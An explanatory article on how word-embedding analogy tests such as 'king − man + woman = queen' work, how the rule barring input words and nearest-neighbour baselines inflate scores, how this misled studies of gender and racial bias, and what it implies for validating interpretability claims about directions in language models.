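# What the failure of word-embedding analogy tests teaches about validating interpretability claims

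## What did the word analogy test measure, and what was concluded from it?

The word analogy test evaluates word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside language software. A typical question is "man is to woman as king is to what?", and a program answers it by adding and subtracting the lists. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and two groups of co-authors reported that this arithmetic often gives a result close to the list for the right word. The example "king − man + woman = queen" became famous, and many researchers took it as evidence that a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values, stores a relation such as male to female as a constant direction in space. Researchers have since disagreed about how well the test supports that conclusion. Their disagreement matters for interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers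 inside neural networks represent and how the networks use them. Researchers in that field often make claims about directions and check them with similar tests.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a program computes from the words that appear near a given word in text. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word few English readers will know. Someone who sees it near "garlic" and "rice", where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, will guess that it is a leafy green.

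The simplest embedding represents a word as a vector of counts of how often it appears near other words. In the textbook's Wikipedia counts, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "data" 8 times, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "data" 1,683 times.

Such rows are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. Word2vec, a program released by Mikolov and his colleagues in 2013, learns much shorter vectors, typically of 300 numbers. Its skip-gram version uses the vector of each word in a large body of text to predict the words around it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, and nobody chooses what each number means.

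To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vectors' lengths do not affect the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Calculated from only the Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", the cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018.

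### The offset method

In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) write an analogy question as a : a* :: b : b*, which reads "a is to a* as b is to b*". The task is to find b* given the other three words. In the famous example, a is "man", a* is "woman" and b is "king".

The offset is the difference a* − a. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", entry by entry, gives a new vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the first word to the second. The offset method, which Levy and Goldberg named 3CosAdd, carries that arrow over to the third word:

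1. Compute the offset a* − a.
2. Add it to the vector for b. The result, b + a* − a, is a target point.
3. Compute the cosine between the target and every word in the candidate set, the answers that the test allows. That is the whole vocabulary apart from the three input words.
4. Answer with the word whose cosine is highest.

As a formula, with x running over the candidate set:

b* = argmax cos(x, b + a* − a)

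"Argmax" means the x that makes the expression largest. The method needs this search because the target point almost never coincides with a word. In *Word2Vec*, Church (2016) ran the king question, and "queen" scored highest, at 0.71, ahead of "monarch" at 0.62 and "princess" at 0.59.

Levy and Goldberg also showed that, if every vector has length 1, the method chooses the word x that maximises cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*). It therefore looks for a word that is similar to "king" and to "woman" and unlike "man". Their multiplicative variant, 3CosMul, chooses the x that maximises cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001), which keeps one large similarity from outweighing the other two.

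### From animals to the Google test set

Forty years earlier, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) had proposed in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* that human memory holds concepts as points in a space, and that A is to B as C is to D when the arrow from A to B equals the arrow from C to D, so that the four points form a parallelogram. They tested this on a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how unlike the animals were. They gave 35 students thirty problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four animals to choose from. The model puts the ideal answer at the point C + B − A and predicts that people will favour the option closest to it. That option drew 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

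Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, applied the parallelogram to vectors learned by a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a running state forward. They trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news, then tested the vectors on grammar questions such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" The answer could be any word in a vocabulary of about 82,000, so random guessing would score a small fraction of a percent.

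Their best vectors, which joined the output of several networks into 1,600 numbers per word, answered 39.6% of these syntactic questions. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses word counts, reached at most 16.5% when trained on the same text. Scores for the recurrent network's vectors rose with size, from 16.2% with 80 numbers per word to 28.5% with 320 and 34.7% with 640. The result impressed people in large part because the network had been trained only to predict text, not to form parallelograms.

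A bigger test followed the same year in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). The researchers wrote lists of word pairs by hand and joined the pairs within each list into questions. For example, combining each of 23 gender pairs with the other 22 gives 506 questions. The whole collection, which became the Google test set, has 14 categories and 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are "semantic" questions about the world and 10,675 are "syntactic" questions about word forms. The counts for single categories below come from *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016).

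| Category | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | | |
| Common capitals | Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway | 506 |
| All capitals | Astana : Kazakhstan :: Harare : Zimbabwe | 4,524 |
| Currencies | Angola : kwanza :: Iran : rial | 866 |
| US cities and states | Chicago : Illinois :: Stockton : California | 2,467 |
| Gender | brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter | 506 |
| **Syntactic** | | |
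| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently :: rapid : rapidly | 992 |
| Opposites | possibly : impossibly :: ethical : unethical | 812 |
| Comparatives | great : greater :: tough : tougher | 1,332 |
| Superlatives | easy : easiest :: lucky : luckiest | 1,122 |
| Present participles | think : thinking :: read : reading | 1,056 |
| Nationalities | Switzerland : Swiss :: Cambodia : Cambodian | 1,599 |
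| Past tense | walking : walked :: swimming : swam | 1,560 |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice :: dollar : dollars | 1,332 |
| Third-person verbs | work : works :: speak : speaks | 870 |

An answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so synonyms are marked wrong. The best vectors in the paper scored 65.6%. They came from a skip-gram model with 1,000 numbers per word, trained on six billion words of Google News. Vectors from an earlier recurrent network of Mikolov's scored 24.6% on the same questions. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of relying on one, improved the result by about ten percentage points.

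Mikolov and colleagues presented the test as a measure of word vector quality. They expected vectors that did well on it to be more useful in applications such as machine translation and question answering. Other groups also adopted it as a measure of quality. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) put the scores of contemporary embeddings at roughly 40% to 75%, with wide variation between kinds of relation.

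### From a score to a claim about the inside of a model

The test had a second career as a piece of evidence. Rogers and colleagues call the offset method the "poster child" of word embeddings, and Church credits the king and queen example with drawing users to word2vec: anyone could download the program and watch "queen" come out. What people took from the example goes well beyond a benchmark result. Written out, the inference has four steps:

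1. The offset method answers a large share of analogy questions correctly.
2. Therefore word pairs that share a relation have nearly parallel offsets. The arrow from "king" to "queen" matches the arrow from "man" to "woman".
3. Therefore the embedding stores the relation as a direction. There is one vector for "male to female", and adding it to any masculine word leads to the feminine one.
4. Therefore we understand part of the representation. Out of hundreds of dimensions without labels, we can point to a direction and say what it means.

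These statements are about different things. A score is the number of correct words. Parallelism concerns the angles between arrows, which can be measured without asking any analogy questions. The claim that the embedding stores a relation as a direction also covers untested word pairs, and it implies that the direction represents that relation rather than some other difference between the words. A claim of understanding adds a human description and the expectation that the description will stay accurate when someone relies on it.

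Researchers often drew conclusions about the geometry of the embedding space directly from the test score. According to Linzen, they usually took success on the test to mean that the space represents systematic relations between words as consistent offsets. Rogers and colleagues list as one of the test's assumptions that the score reflects how far an embedding encodes linguistic relations. A university lecture, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), still teaches relationships as directions in the space, using a parallelogram in which grape − vine + tree comes out near "apple".

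Levy and Goldberg concluded instead that the patterns are already present in the statistics of the text and that the network preserves them well. They built vectors from weighted neighbour counts, without a neural network, and ran them on the Google test set. With 3CosMul, the count vectors answered 68.2% of the questions correctly and the word2vec vectors 66.7%. Their conclusion is still compatible with the claim that directions in the vector space represent relations between words.

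The belief that directions in the embedding space have meanings is an interpretability claim. A word2vec vector is a by-product of training on a prediction task, and its entries have no labels. Saying that one direction means "male to female" describes part of a learned system in terms people understand. It also suggests that we could read a word's gender from its position, or change the gender by moving the point.

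### The same claim about language models

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also process text in a series of layers, computing a vector at each layer for every word or word fragment. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. The activations for "king" change with the sentence around it, unlike the single fixed vector that word2vec assigns to the word.

The linear representation hypothesis applies the earlier claim about word embeddings to activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave the hypothesis its popular form: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any property of the input that might interest a researcher, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a statement is true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think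 the king and queen regularity probably helped make the idea prominent. They counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

Representation engineering, a family of practical techniques for reading and steering a model through directions in its activations, also depends on this hypothesis. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) cites word2vec arithmetic as early evidence for it.

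The link to the analogy test is clearest in a formal version of the idea. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues started in 2024 from pairs that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen", and separated three meanings of "linear". The first is that all the pairs lie along a shared direction or small set of directions, which is the parallelogram from the analogy test. The second is that a simple linear formula can measure the concept from the activations. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output.

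The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has not held up. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for current language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak form is only that some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could refute it. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim.

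### The tools that now do the work

One way interpretability researchers back such claims is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a linear probe on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The probe identified with 99% accuracy whether a square held the current player's stone or the opponent's.

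Feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For example, when a model classifies a film review as positive, each word gets a score for how much it contributed to that classification.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers, or another language model, then describe each feature based on the texts that activate it. In the best-known case, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

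In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. When the Anthropic team turned up the bridge feature, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Lee and colleagues contrast interventions with probes to separate two claims that papers often conflate. A probe can show that a representation has formed, meaning that a feature can be read from the activations, while interventions address whether the model uses that representation to produce its answer.

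All these methods raise the question of construct validity, a term from psychology and educational testing for the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. A spelling test may measure spelling very well but intelligence poorly, even if it is marked correctly. The analogy test's score is the percentage of questions for which the nearest allowed word is exactly the expected one, and the property it is meant to measure is the consistency of offsets. The test has construct validity to the extent that the percentage rises and falls with that consistency and little else.

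## What happens when the input words are allowed as answers?

When the input words are allowed as answers, the offset method usually returns one of them. The standard test hides this by excluding the three input words from the candidates. Linzen measured how much this exclusion contributes by putting the words back, using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the word nearest to the target point b + a* − a was b in 93% of cases, a* in another 5%, and never a. The typical answer to "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" would therefore be "scream". At most 2% of the answers could be right, whereas the same vectors scored about 60% when the input words were excluded.

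Other researchers found smaller but still large falls. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, altered the usual analogy programs to allow input words as answers, and ran the Google test set on Google's word2vec vectors, trained on news articles. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, made the same comparison with vectors from GloVe, a program that learns from counts of neighbouring words. The table's word2vec figures come from the 2019 preprint by Nissim and colleagues, where every question counts equally, and its GloVe figures come from Schluter.

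| Vectors | Method | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, 300 numbers per word | 3CosAdd | 74% | 21% |
| word2vec, 300 numbers per word | 3CosMul | 75% | 47% |
| GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 3CosAdd | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| GloVe, 100 numbers per word | 3CosAdd | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word | 3CosAdd | 71.9% | 19.4% |

3CosMul loses less, probably because it gives less weight to b's perfect similarity to itself. Of the three sets of GloVe vectors, the longest score best when the input words are barred and worst when they are allowed, so using the test to choose between embeddings makes the choice depend on a rule that has nothing to do with the vectors. Schluter found that every piece of test software examined barred the input words. When the program wrongly returned an input word, that word was b 99% of the time.

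### A worked example without a shared direction

A small example shows how a test that bars b can give full marks to an embedding in which the two offsets have nothing in common. Take five words in a space of three dimensions, each with a vector of length 1:

- a = (−0.954, 0, −0.3)
- a* = (−0.954, 0, 0.3)
- b = (1, 0, 0)
- b* = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the expected answer
- a distractor, (0.5, −0.866, 0)

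The offset a* − a is (0, 0, 0.6), and the offset b* − b is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). Their dot product is 0, so the offsets are at right angles. If the test measured parallelism, the embedding should fail this question.

The offset method adds (0, 0, 0.6) to b and gets the target point (1, 0, 0.6). The cosines with the target are:

| Word | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| b | 0.86 |
| b* | 0.69 |
| distractor | 0.43 |
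| a* | −0.66 |
| a | −0.97 |

The nearest word is b. With b barred, the answer is b*, and the test marks it correct.

Adding the offset did not change the ranking in this example. Before the program added it, the cosines of b, b* and the distractor with b were 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Adding it divided all three by 1.17, the length of the target vector. The word b* came second because it was already the closest neighbour of b. Baselines that ignore the offset can show how often this happens on real questions.

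Suppose instead that a* − a had been (−0.2, 0.6, 0), exactly parallel to b* − b. The target would have landed on b*, with a cosine of 1 compared with 0.8 for b, so the method would have answered correctly whether or not the test excluded b. The standard rule therefore gives the same score to an embedding with parallel offsets and one with perpendicular offsets. Their scores differ only when b is allowed as an answer.

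### Why b wins

Researchers' first explanation was that offsets are too short. If "scream" and "screaming" have almost the same vector, the difference between them is close to zero, and adding it to b leaves the target close to b. Rogers and colleagues concluded that the offset's effect is typically too small to move the target to a different word. Schluter wrote that the two words of a pair often cancel each other out.

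Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed that the length of the offsets cannot be the cause. The offset b* − b leads from b to b*, and offsets in a relation have similar lengths, so a* − a is long enough to cover about the same distance. In the Google News vectors, the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The same holds on a smaller scale in the worked example, where the offsets have lengths of 0.60 and 0.63 and b is still the top answer.

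The trouble is the direction. For vectors of length 1, the answer b* beats b when the target has a larger product with b* than with b:

(b + a* − a) · (b* − b) > 0

Multiplying out, and using the fact that b · b = 1 and b · b* = cos(b, b*), gives the condition

(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The left side measures the similarity of the two offsets. The right side is the cosine distance between b and b*, which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. So b scores higher than b* whenever the similarity of the offsets is smaller than the distance between b and b*. In the worked example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.2. Fournier and colleagues found that the condition also holds approximately for vectors of other lengths, because b and b* tend to be about equally long.

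The condition is simpler when both offsets have the same length. The squared length of b* − b is 2 − 2cos(b, b*), twice the cosine distance, so the lengths cancel and b* beats b only if the cosine of the angle between the offsets is above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. On the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.30 between the offsets of grammatical inflections in the Google News vectors. The averages for the other three groups of relations were even lower, so b* usually cannot beat b with offsets like these.

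On the short-offset explanation, the target point stays near b. According to Fournier and colleagues, it moves far from b, in a direction away from every word in the vocabulary, and b is still the answer because all the other words are even less similar to the target.

A low score with the input words allowed is also weak evidence against regularity. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space typically have a cosine between -0.06 and 0.06. Offsets with an average cosine of 0.30 are well above that range but still fail the 60-degree requirement, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. The test is too lenient when the input words are barred, but allowing them requires more parallelism than a real but loose regularity would have. Neither percentage measures how consistent the offsets are, so Fournier and colleagues measured that directly.

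### Right answers that the rule forbids

Candidate exclusion can also lower a score, because in some questions an input word is the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : white. The program can't return "white" because the question contains it, so even a perfect embedding would get this question wrong.

Rogers and colleagues noticed the problem through an odd result. The offset method was more accurate the more similar a* and b* were, but its accuracy dropped for pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or more. They attributed the drop to questions in which a* and b* are the same word. These questions are common in relations such as country and language, thing and colour, animal and young, or animal and shelter, since several countries share a language and several animals share a name for their young.

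Nissim and colleagues add cases from grammar and geography. The past tense of "split" is "split", and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. Each spelling has only one vector, so the right answer to such a question is b. In "cat is to animal as dog is to animal", the right answer is a*. The Google test set avoids this difficulty because the four words in each of its analogies are all different.

Allowing the input words as answers usually lowers accuracy, but Fournier and colleagues found that it sometimes raises it on the Bigger Analogy Test Set. With the Google News vectors, accuracy on inflections fell from 68.6% to 9.9% when they allowed the input words. On encyclopedic relations, which include colours, languages and animals, it rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%. Three of the five other embeddings they tested also improved on that group. This is probably because the program could now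 give correct answers that the rule had forbidden. Some of these were presumably lucky, since a method that nearly always returns an input word will be right whenever that word happens to be the answer.

### Would people not rule them out too?

Candidate exclusion can be defended as common sense, since nobody who hears "man is to woman as king is to what?" replies "king". Part of the rule also has a basis in theory. Nissim and colleagues note that Peter Turney's formal definition of analogy indirectly requires the second and fourth words to differ, which rules out "king" as the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?" Mikolov and colleagues also disclosed the rule in their paper.

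Linzen accepts that a person with a reasonable grasp of the task would probably exclude the three input words, but argues that building this rule into the solver, while it may well improve the score, makes the score doubtful evidence of how the space is organised. A person rules out "king" because they understand the question, whereas the program follows a rule that a programmer wrote and that doesn't depend on the vectors.

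The defence is sound if the goal is a program that solves analogy questions, since any sensible rule is acceptable there, but not if the goal is to find out whether offsets are parallel. The rule contributes to the published percentage, which is presented as if it came from parallel offsets alone. Disclosure did not prevent this confusion. Several later papers mention the rule, but Nissim and colleagues believed that few people in the field knew of it, and the responses to the first version of their paper confirmed this.

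Researchers still use the test. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) compares newly trained GloVe vectors with the 2014 originals on the Google questions and on 8,000 grammatical ones, and *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compares models on analogies with several scoring methods. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) uses a different scoring rule. It ranks all 2,196,015 words in a vocabulary by their cosine with the target and counts how often the answers that people or language models gave fall within a chosen top percentage. The top 1% would hold almost 22,000 words, so allowing or excluding the three input words makes almost no difference, but a hit is also much weaker evidence than an exact match would be.

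### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

Excluding the input words as answers misled the public most when researchers used analogies to look for prejudice. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that the Google News vectors completed the analogy in the title with "homemaker" and returned "nurse" for "father is to doctor as mother is to what?" A similar analogy, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", became a standard example of sexism in software.

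The arithmetic behind that line is doctor − man + woman, the same as for "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" Here "doctor" is b, the word the program nearly always returns when input words are allowed as answers. The standard rule excludes input words, so no embedding could have produced "doctor". Anyone who reads "nurse" as a sign of prejudice wrongly assumes that an unprejudiced embedding would have done so.

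Nissim and colleagues ran three such questions on the Google News vectors under both rules. 3CosAdd and 3CosMul gave the same answers:

| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

Even with "doctor" excluded as an answer, the top result for "man is to doctor as woman is to X" was "gynecologist", not the "nurse" of the famous version. "Nurse" came first when the query used "he" and "she" instead.

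The answer "doctor" in the right-hand column is little evidence about whether the vectors are gender-biased, because the method returns b for almost any question when the input words are allowed. The middle column does provide some evidence. After Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender component from words that should be neutral, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gave "physician". So barring the input words does not by itself force a stereotyped answer, and the vectors' association of "nurse" with women did affect the result. The question with the input words barred shows which near neighbour of "doctor" leans towards the female words. That association is real, but it is a much weaker finding than the sentence "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" suggests.

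### Thresholds and vocabularies

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a more systematic method, which does not depend on a researcher thinking of "doctor" in the first place. It starts from the pair "she" and "he" and searches for any two words x and y whose difference runs in the same direction:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold δ (delta) keeps the two words close enough in meaning to be worth comparing. Without it, the best partner for the vast majority of words is "her". Bolukbasi and colleagues set δ to 1, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees between x and y. They searched 26,377 words selected from the 50,000 most frequent.

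Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and rated 72 pairs, such as queen–king, as appropriate. Because the workers judged the whole list, nobody could select only the most shocking pairs. The method still cannot produce the pair doctor–doctor, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction and scores 0. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the ordinary offset method in their appendix, where they explain that that method excludes x as an answer because x would often be the closest word to itself.

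The settings matter as well. Nissim and colleagues fixed "doctor" as one word of the pair, used "man" and "woman" as the starting pair, and varied the threshold and the number of words searched:

| Most frequent words searched | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
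| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

With the original settings, the 50,000 most frequent words and a threshold of 1, the answer is "midwife". "Gynecologist" is narrowly excluded because it is the 51,839th most frequent word. "Computer programmer" is also excluded, at 57,255, so this method could not have produced the analogy in the paper's title, which came from 3CosAdd. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the threshold because it often worked well in practice, and a better one is hard to find because there is no list of correct answers to tune it against. But a reader who sees only "nurse" or only "doctors" cannot know that a small change in either setting would have replaced one with the other.

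### A reversed question and a selective answer

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended this work from gender to race and religion, using vectors trained on Reddit posts. Nissim and colleagues found, and confirmed with the researchers, that the analogy in the title was a mistake because the question had been entered the wrong way round. The program had answered "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?", and "police" was among the answers. This result was the opposite of the one in the title, yet it had seemed to support the same conclusion.

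Manzini and colleagues corrected the error in two later versions of the paper, which list different analogies under the old title. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce them from the same five sets of vectors and came closest with 3CosAdd. They left the input words in, and recorded the average position of each reported word in the list of answers:

- In the second version, an input word came ahead of the reported answer in five of the six analogies. For three of the six, the reported word was not the top answer but one from further down the first ten. "Asian is to yuppie as caucasian is to hillbilly", for example, had "hillbilly" in fifth place on average and "yuppie" in first.
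- In the third version, they could not reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies with any of the three methods they tried, even among the top ten answers. In "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen", the last word was in position 212 on average. In "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone", it was in position 7,172.

Some of that gap may come from a difference in method. Manzini and colleagues wrote that they used the analogy task of Bolukbasi and colleagues and kept only analogies that appeared in all five sets of vectors, but Nissim and colleagues could not tell which formula they had used, which is a reason for caution. Examples from the Manzini paper had meanwhile appeared in the presidential address at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference.

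Selective reporting can begin with the choice of query. People ask about women and doctors because they expect a stereotype, and they seldom say what an unbiased answer would be. They then go down the list of answers and pick the word that fits the stereotype. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also print the nine above it.

The full list of answers can change the interpretation. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the first ten answers include "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife". Nissim and colleagues point out that people in these jobs have only female patients, so "man" might be related to "doctor" as patient to professional. When they asked "man is to doctor as dog is to what?", the answer was "veterinarian", which makes sense as the professional who treats dogs but not as a job that dogs do.

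### Better evidence of bias

Word embeddings do carry social biases, and tests that don't search for a single winning word show this more reliably. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran one such test in the same paper. They ranked occupation names by their position along the direction from "he" to "she", and compared this ranking with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The rank correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The test used every occupation, with no rule excluding any word.

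Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity, without giving it any gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% after it.

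In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the leaning correctly for 98.25% of them with the original vectors and 88.88% with the treated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The second result is more informative because the treatment had removed the he–she direction from the neutral words. The researchers had used that direction to choose and label the words, which may have helped the classifier with the original vectors. With the treated vectors, it could still recover the leaning from the words' similarities to one another. "Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it remained close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

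Gonen and Goldberg call stereotyped analogies "party tricks". They worry instead about harm from something like a program that screens job applications and learns to favour men based on words that never mention gender.

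## How much of the score could be had without the relation?

A program can get a good part of the analogy score without computing an offset, because in some categories the expected answer is often the nearest neighbour of b. To measure how often this happens, Linzen built baselines that run the same test with part of the offset method removed. If a baseline still answers a question correctly, the removed part was not needed for that answer.

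### Removing the offset piece by piece

The baselines differ from the offset method only in their target point. The last column of the table gives the quantity that the search maximises when all vectors have length 1.

| Method | Target point | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Offset method | b + a* − a | cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) |
| IGNORE-A | b + a* | cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) |
| ONLY-B | b | cos(x, b) |
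| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | cos(x, b) − cos(x, a*) + cos(x, a) |

For the question "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", ONLY-B returns the nearest neighbour of "Oslo". It doesn't use the example pair, so it has no information that the question is about countries.

IGNORE-A looks for a word close to both "Greece" and "Oslo". It leaves out "Athens", so there is no offset, but including "Greece" still makes countries more likely answers. "Norway" fits well, even though the method never compares "Athens" with "Greece".

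ADD-OPPOSITE applies the whole offset in reverse, starting at "Oslo" and moving away from "Greece" and towards "Athens". If the answer is still "Norway", the offset's direction cannot explain it.

Linzen's most striking results were on plural nouns, where ONLY-B scored 70% and even ADD-OPPOSITE scored 45%. According to Rogers and colleagues, the offset method improved on ONLY-B by only about ten percentage points. A question such as "mouse is to mice as dollar is to what?" therefore mostly tests whether "dollars" is the nearest neighbour of "dollar". But the baselines did poorly on superlatives, and the offset method beat them in all 14 categories of the Google test set, though by widely varying margins.

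A high baseline does not show that the offsets are inconsistent, because singular and plural nouns could be nearest neighbours and still have perfectly parallel offsets. But with ONLY-B at 70%, the offset can add at most 30 points, so the plural score is weak evidence for or against parallelism.

Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, ran a similar check on 152,251 questions pooled from four test sets. They scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word comes first among the candidates, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth. Their baseline ranked the candidates twice, once by similarity to b alone and once by similarity to a* alone, and kept whichever ranking put the right word higher. This favors the baseline, since a real solver could not know which ranking to keep.

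The offset method improved on this baseline by 0.165 on average. For the plurals in the Google test set, it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.711 to 0.841, and for common capitals from 0.200 to 0.950. Across 95 categories of word meaning, such as opposites and parts of things, the average gain was about zero.

The large gain on capitals depends on the baseline, so it is weaker evidence for a capital-of direction than it appears. Finley and colleagues considered a* and b separately, so their baseline misses a word that is fairly close to both but not the closest to either. IGNORE-A can find such a word, and in one of the embeddings Linzen tested, it accounted for much of the accuracy on common capitals.

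### Asking the question backwards

Linzen's other test reverses each question. "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to California" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?", with "Stockton" as the expected answer. If the score measured only the consistency of offsets, reversal should make no difference. The forward question misses its answer by

(b + a* − a) − b*

and the reversed question misses by

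(b* + a − a*) − b

which is the same vector with its sign changed. Both targets lie equally far from the right word. A change in accuracy must come from something else, chiefly from how many other words lie near each answer.

Accuracy fell in most categories, by 11 percentage points on average. The categories in which the offset method lost most tended to be those in which ONLY-B also lost most. The correlation between the two changes was 0.72, though with only 14 categories the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. But if the score depends on offsets alone, ONLY-B, which contains no offset, should not predict the offset method's losses at all.

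Accuracy fell furthest on US cities when the questions were reversed, from 69% to 17%. Linzen attributes the drop to the relation being many-to-one: a state has many cities, so the offsets from two particular cities to their states are unlikely to match exactly. A loose match is enough to answer the forward question because there are few states to confuse. Answering the reversed question requires picking Stockton out of all the cities in California, and the test marks Sacramento wrong.

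That explanation doesn't cover common capitals, where the score fell from 90% to 53% even though each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. Countries probably lie close to other countries, so a search starting from "Norway" has more wrong answers nearby than one starting from "Oslo".

### Which embedding gives the most evidence?

Researchers used the analogy score to choose between embeddings, and the baselines can change that choice. Linzen compared three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed only in their context window, the number of words used in training on either side of each word. The baseline scores below are calculated by subtracting Linzen's margins from the overall scores.

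| Context window | Offset method | ONLY-B | IGNORE-A | Gain over ONLY-B | Gain over IGNORE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 11% | 12% | 42 points | 41 points |
| 5 words | 60% | 24% | 31% | 36 points | 29 points |
| 10 words | 58% | 25% | 32% | 33 points | 26 points |

The embedding with the two-word window has the lowest score but the largest gains, and Linzen concluded that it gave the most evidence for consistent offsets. In the other two embeddings, IGNORE-A alone reached more than half of the published score.

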